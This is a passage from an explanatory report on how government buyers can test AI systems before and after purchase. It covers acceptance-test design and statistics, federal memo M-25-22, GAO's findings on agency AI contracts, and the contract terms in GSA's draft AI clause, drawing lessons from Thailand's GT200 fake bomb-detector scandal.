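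The army learned much more from this failure than it would have from a pass. A detector that misses explosives 40% of the time would still score at least 10 out of 20 in about 87% of tests. Even a perfect score would rule out only miss rates above about 14%, close to what the rule of three gives. Every trial in the Thai test also had explosives in one of the boxes, so the test could not measure how often the device would react when there were none, as was the case with most of the people soldiers scanned.

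Twenty trials were enough because the maker's claims were so far from the truth. Few AI products are as useless as the GT200, and a buyer is more likely to be choosing between a system that is wrong 4% of the time and one that is wrong 10% of the time. Telling those two apart takes a larger test, but an ordinary office can still run it.

### Designing an acceptance test

An acceptance test is one that a system must pass before the buyer takes delivery or pays. Suppose a benefits office is considering an AI system that reads claim forms and enters the details. The office first has to decide what counts as an error, for example any wrong entry that would change the amount paid. It then chooses the number of test claims and the pass mark. The table shows how often systems with different true error rates would pass two possible tests:

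| Test | System with 4% errors | System with 7% errors | System with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 claims, at most 1 error | 81% | 59% | 39% |
| 300 claims, at most 20 errors | 99% | 47% | 3% |

The small test can hardly distinguish the three systems. The large one separates the best from the worst, though a system with 7% errors could pass or fail. If 7% would be unacceptable, the office needs a stricter pass mark or more claims in the test. It should write down the pass mark before anyone sees a result, because officials who have waited a year for a system will be tempted to accept 24 errors as close enough. It should also limit retakes, because a system with 10% errors has a 3% chance of passing the large test in one attempt but about a 14% chance of passing at least once in five.

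Accuracy alone is a poor pass mark for a system that looks for something rare. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, a program that flags no claims is 98% accurate. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* advises buyers to also look at precision, the share of flagged cases that really are fraudulent, and recall, the share of fraudulent cases that are flagged. Raising one often lowers the other, so the office should set a minimum for each.

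The test claims should be a random sample of the office's own recent work. Two experienced clerks can separately work out the right answer for each claim, without seeing the system's output, and then settle their disagreements. If each clerk spends 10 minutes per claim, 300 claims will take 100 hours of staff time. The wages for those hours are a significant expense for a small office, but modest compared with the price of most government software contracts.

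The vendor must not see the claims beforehand. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), the White House memo known as M-25-22, has directed federal agencies since April 2025 to use test data that they define themselves and that the vendor cannot access. Vendors must also give agencies the access and time to finish an independent evaluation. However, the memo allows an agency to leave the testing to the vendor when that is "most appropriate", provided the agency watches closely and, if practicable, gets enough detail to reproduce the results. The memo therefore does not firmly require independent evaluation, although its admirers sometimes read it that way.

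Many AI products run on the vendor's computers, so a buyer reveals its test cases to the vendor the first time it uses them. Vought suggests that agencies consider setting up a test environment on their own networks. An office that can't do this can forbid the vendor to keep the cases or train on them, and can use new cases for the next test.

M-25-22 does not apply to AI for national security systems, but the Pentagon's testing manual has a similar rule. Courtney, a Navy officer, explains in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026) that under the manual, the government's test data should be independent of the contractor's training data. He adds that the armed services label their data differently, so one service may have to reformat its own test data before it can check another's model. The services also don't have to accept each other's test results. If the Navy adapted an Air Force system that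 predicts engine faults, it would test the system again from the beginning. Some retesting is necessary because a ship's turbine differs from a jet engine, but common labels would make the second test cheaper.

A random sample contains few of the hardest cases. If 2% of claims are handwritten, a sample of 300 will include about six. The office can add 100 handwritten claims and set a separate pass mark for them, but it must leave them out of the overall error rate, which they would distort. FEMA could have used this method on the model that confused types of dwelling in its aerial images, by scoring houses, flats and mobile homes separately and adding test images from regions missing from the training data.

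The office also needs to know how accurate its clerks are, and it already has their answers from when they first processed these claims. The comparison depends on the claims that only the clerks or only the system read correctly, because claims that both read correctly don't show which is better. If the system alone was right on 18 claims and the clerks alone on six, the system is probably better, since two equally good readers would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. If clerks will check the system's work in practice, the office should also test that arrangement by having them review its output without telling them where the errors are.

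Finally, the office repeats the test whenever the vendor changes the model. M-25-22 requires contracts to let agencies evaluate a system regularly, for instance every three or six months. The office can reuse the old claims to check whether the change made the system worse at handling them, but it also needs a sample of current claims.

### What went wrong in federal contracts

The officials who spoke to GAO had learned some of this from experience. The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. The programme's managers then found they could not hold vendors to the weekly deliveries they needed. They have since been adding performance measures before awarding follow-on contracts. They also gave several vendors relatively small contracts to test the vendors' products before committing to larger purchases.

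Awarding several small contracts at once suits a buyer that can't judge proposals on paper, because the buyer can test every product on the same cases and lose little money on the ones that fail. GAO does not report how the vendors' products compared or whether Maven's later contracts produced more accurate models.

FEMA had trouble with two systems. One used generative AI to help local communities write plans for reducing damage from disasters, and FEMA could not require its vendor to run tests after the award. The other was the damage-assessment model. FEMA had not obtained certain data rights when it signed the contract, so it could not share the model's output with state and federal partners after a storm. Staff told the vendor about the model's errors with dwellings but kept no record of what they said, and FEMA later extended its use of that vendor by 12 months. By February 2026, the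 agency had retired both systems.

In January 2023 the Department of Veterans Affairs retired an AI tool that looked for signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey answers, because its small benefit did not justify the cost. A comparison with current practice should lead to decisions like this. But nobody recorded the lessons, even though the department was buying several other AI tools for suicide prevention. A two-page note with the test method, the results and the reason for stopping would have given the next team a starting point.

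Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA had no policy requiring staff to record such lessons, and all four agreed to GAO's recommendation to introduce one. M-25-22 also required GSA to build an online collection of AI contract clauses and other purchasing tools. Only federal executive agencies can use it, so the cities and states that most need ready-made clauses will have to find them elsewhere.

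### Terms worth asking for

A contract can prevent a test as well as secure one. Before the judge intervened in Mexico, the army had turned down a scientist's offer to supervise a trial of the GT200. It said it had to comply with the contract under which it had bought the devices. A buyer should therefore settle six things before it signs:

- the right to test the system in use with its own cases, and to publish the results
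- notice of model changes, with time to try the new version while the old one is still running
- rollback, meaning a return to the old version if the new one fails the test
- prompt reports of incidents, including serious wrong answers as well as security breaches
- payment that depends on test results
- a way to cancel and take its data along in a usable form

M-25-22 requires contracts to allow regular testing, but only encourages agencies to ask for rollback and performance-based payment. Agencies "should consider, where relevant" a term on notice of new features. The memo is weaker still on publication, requiring only that contracts not stop an agency from sharing a vendor's test methods and results internally. Other governments and the public would learn nothing from a test disclosed only within the agency.

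The most ambitious attempt to get such terms was the March 2026 first draft of GSA's AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The government could have run automated tests on the live system at any time, with benchmarks it did not have to reveal, and suspended use until the vendor fixed any problems. Vendors would have had to make a reasonable effort to offer a major new model alongside the old one for 30 days, and a minor one for 15. Vendors would also have had seven days to report a change they found had made the system less safe or less truthful. They would have had to report incidents within 72 hours, but the draft used the definition of an incident in federal information-security law. That definition is about breaches rather than bad answers, so a chatbot that started giving claimants the wrong deadline would probably not have counted.

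Vendors objected to much of this. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Industry Response to Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026) said that audits against undisclosed benchmarks "go well beyond commercial norms", and warned that unusual terms would leave the government with costlier and possibly less capable products. It also said that the incident rules might duplicate existing ones, and that contractors should get more time if the government made them replace an AI product midway through a job. The Chamber objected most strongly to the draft's exit terms, which required vendors to export data so completely that another system could rebuild all the relationships within it. The Chamber said this would expose trade secrets and exclude most commercial cloud software. It proposed requiring at least one open or standard way to export data, which would be enough for many buyers.

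The objection to secret benchmarks is harder to accept, because buyers have the same reason to keep them secret as the benefits office has to hide its test claims. But a vendor that fails a test it can't see can't check whether the test was fair or fix the fault. The buyer can solve this by showing the vendor the cases its system got wrong after each round and replacing them before the next.

GSA had to compromise even though it buys for the whole federal government. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that GSA first postponed the clause at industry's request. The June draft kept the right to test, but Crowell & Moring list several new protections for vendors. A vendor would pay to remove its system only if the government had ended the contract because the vendor failed to correct a breach of the "unbiased AI" principles after written notice.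 The government would also have to disclose enough for the vendor to understand the finding. These protections are reasonable, but neither draft would make a vendor pay removal costs if its system misread too many claims. An agency that wants compensation for ordinary errors has to write its own accuracy standard into the order.

Smaller buyers have less bargaining power, and some cities could not get accuracy figures from their vendors. A buyer has the most influence before it signs, while several vendors still want the work. It may get further by asking for one or two terms than for all six. The right to test should come first, because without test results the buyer can't tell when to use the other terms. A city can also copy the wording of GSA's published drafts for free.

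Thailand would have benefited most from a contract term that withheld payment until the GT200 passed 20 blind trials. With that term, the buyers would almost certainly have kept their money. Instead, the army paid for its GT200s and then had to sue. In 2021 a court ordered the distributor to pay the army 683 million baht, and the case ended only in March 2022, according to Bangkok Post's *Army to return budget for fake bomb detector checks*. To gather evidence, the army hired a government laboratory to examine all 757 devices at 10,000 baht each, as The Nation's *NSTDA explains its THB7.57m test fee for bogus GT-200 bomb detectors* (2022) reports. Thailand's anti-corruption commission found nearly 100 people at fault over the purchases, most of them members of the committees that had bought or accepted the devices.

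Tying payment to results is harder for AI. A system may do badly because the office's scans are poor or its staff misuse it, and a vendor paid for speed may neglect accuracy. Vought warns agencies to check that a measure reflects their goals and that they know how well the system performs at the outset. An acceptance test on an agreed set of claims avoids most of these problems, so it is a better basis for the first payment than a promise of savings.

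The right to cancel is of little use to an agency that has nothing to go back to. In 2012 Thailand's defence minister defended the GT200 by asking what other detectors the forces would use if they gave it up. A benefits office that dismisses its experienced clerks as soon as the AI system arrives could also have no alternative after a bad update, and it would have no experienced staff to mark the next test.
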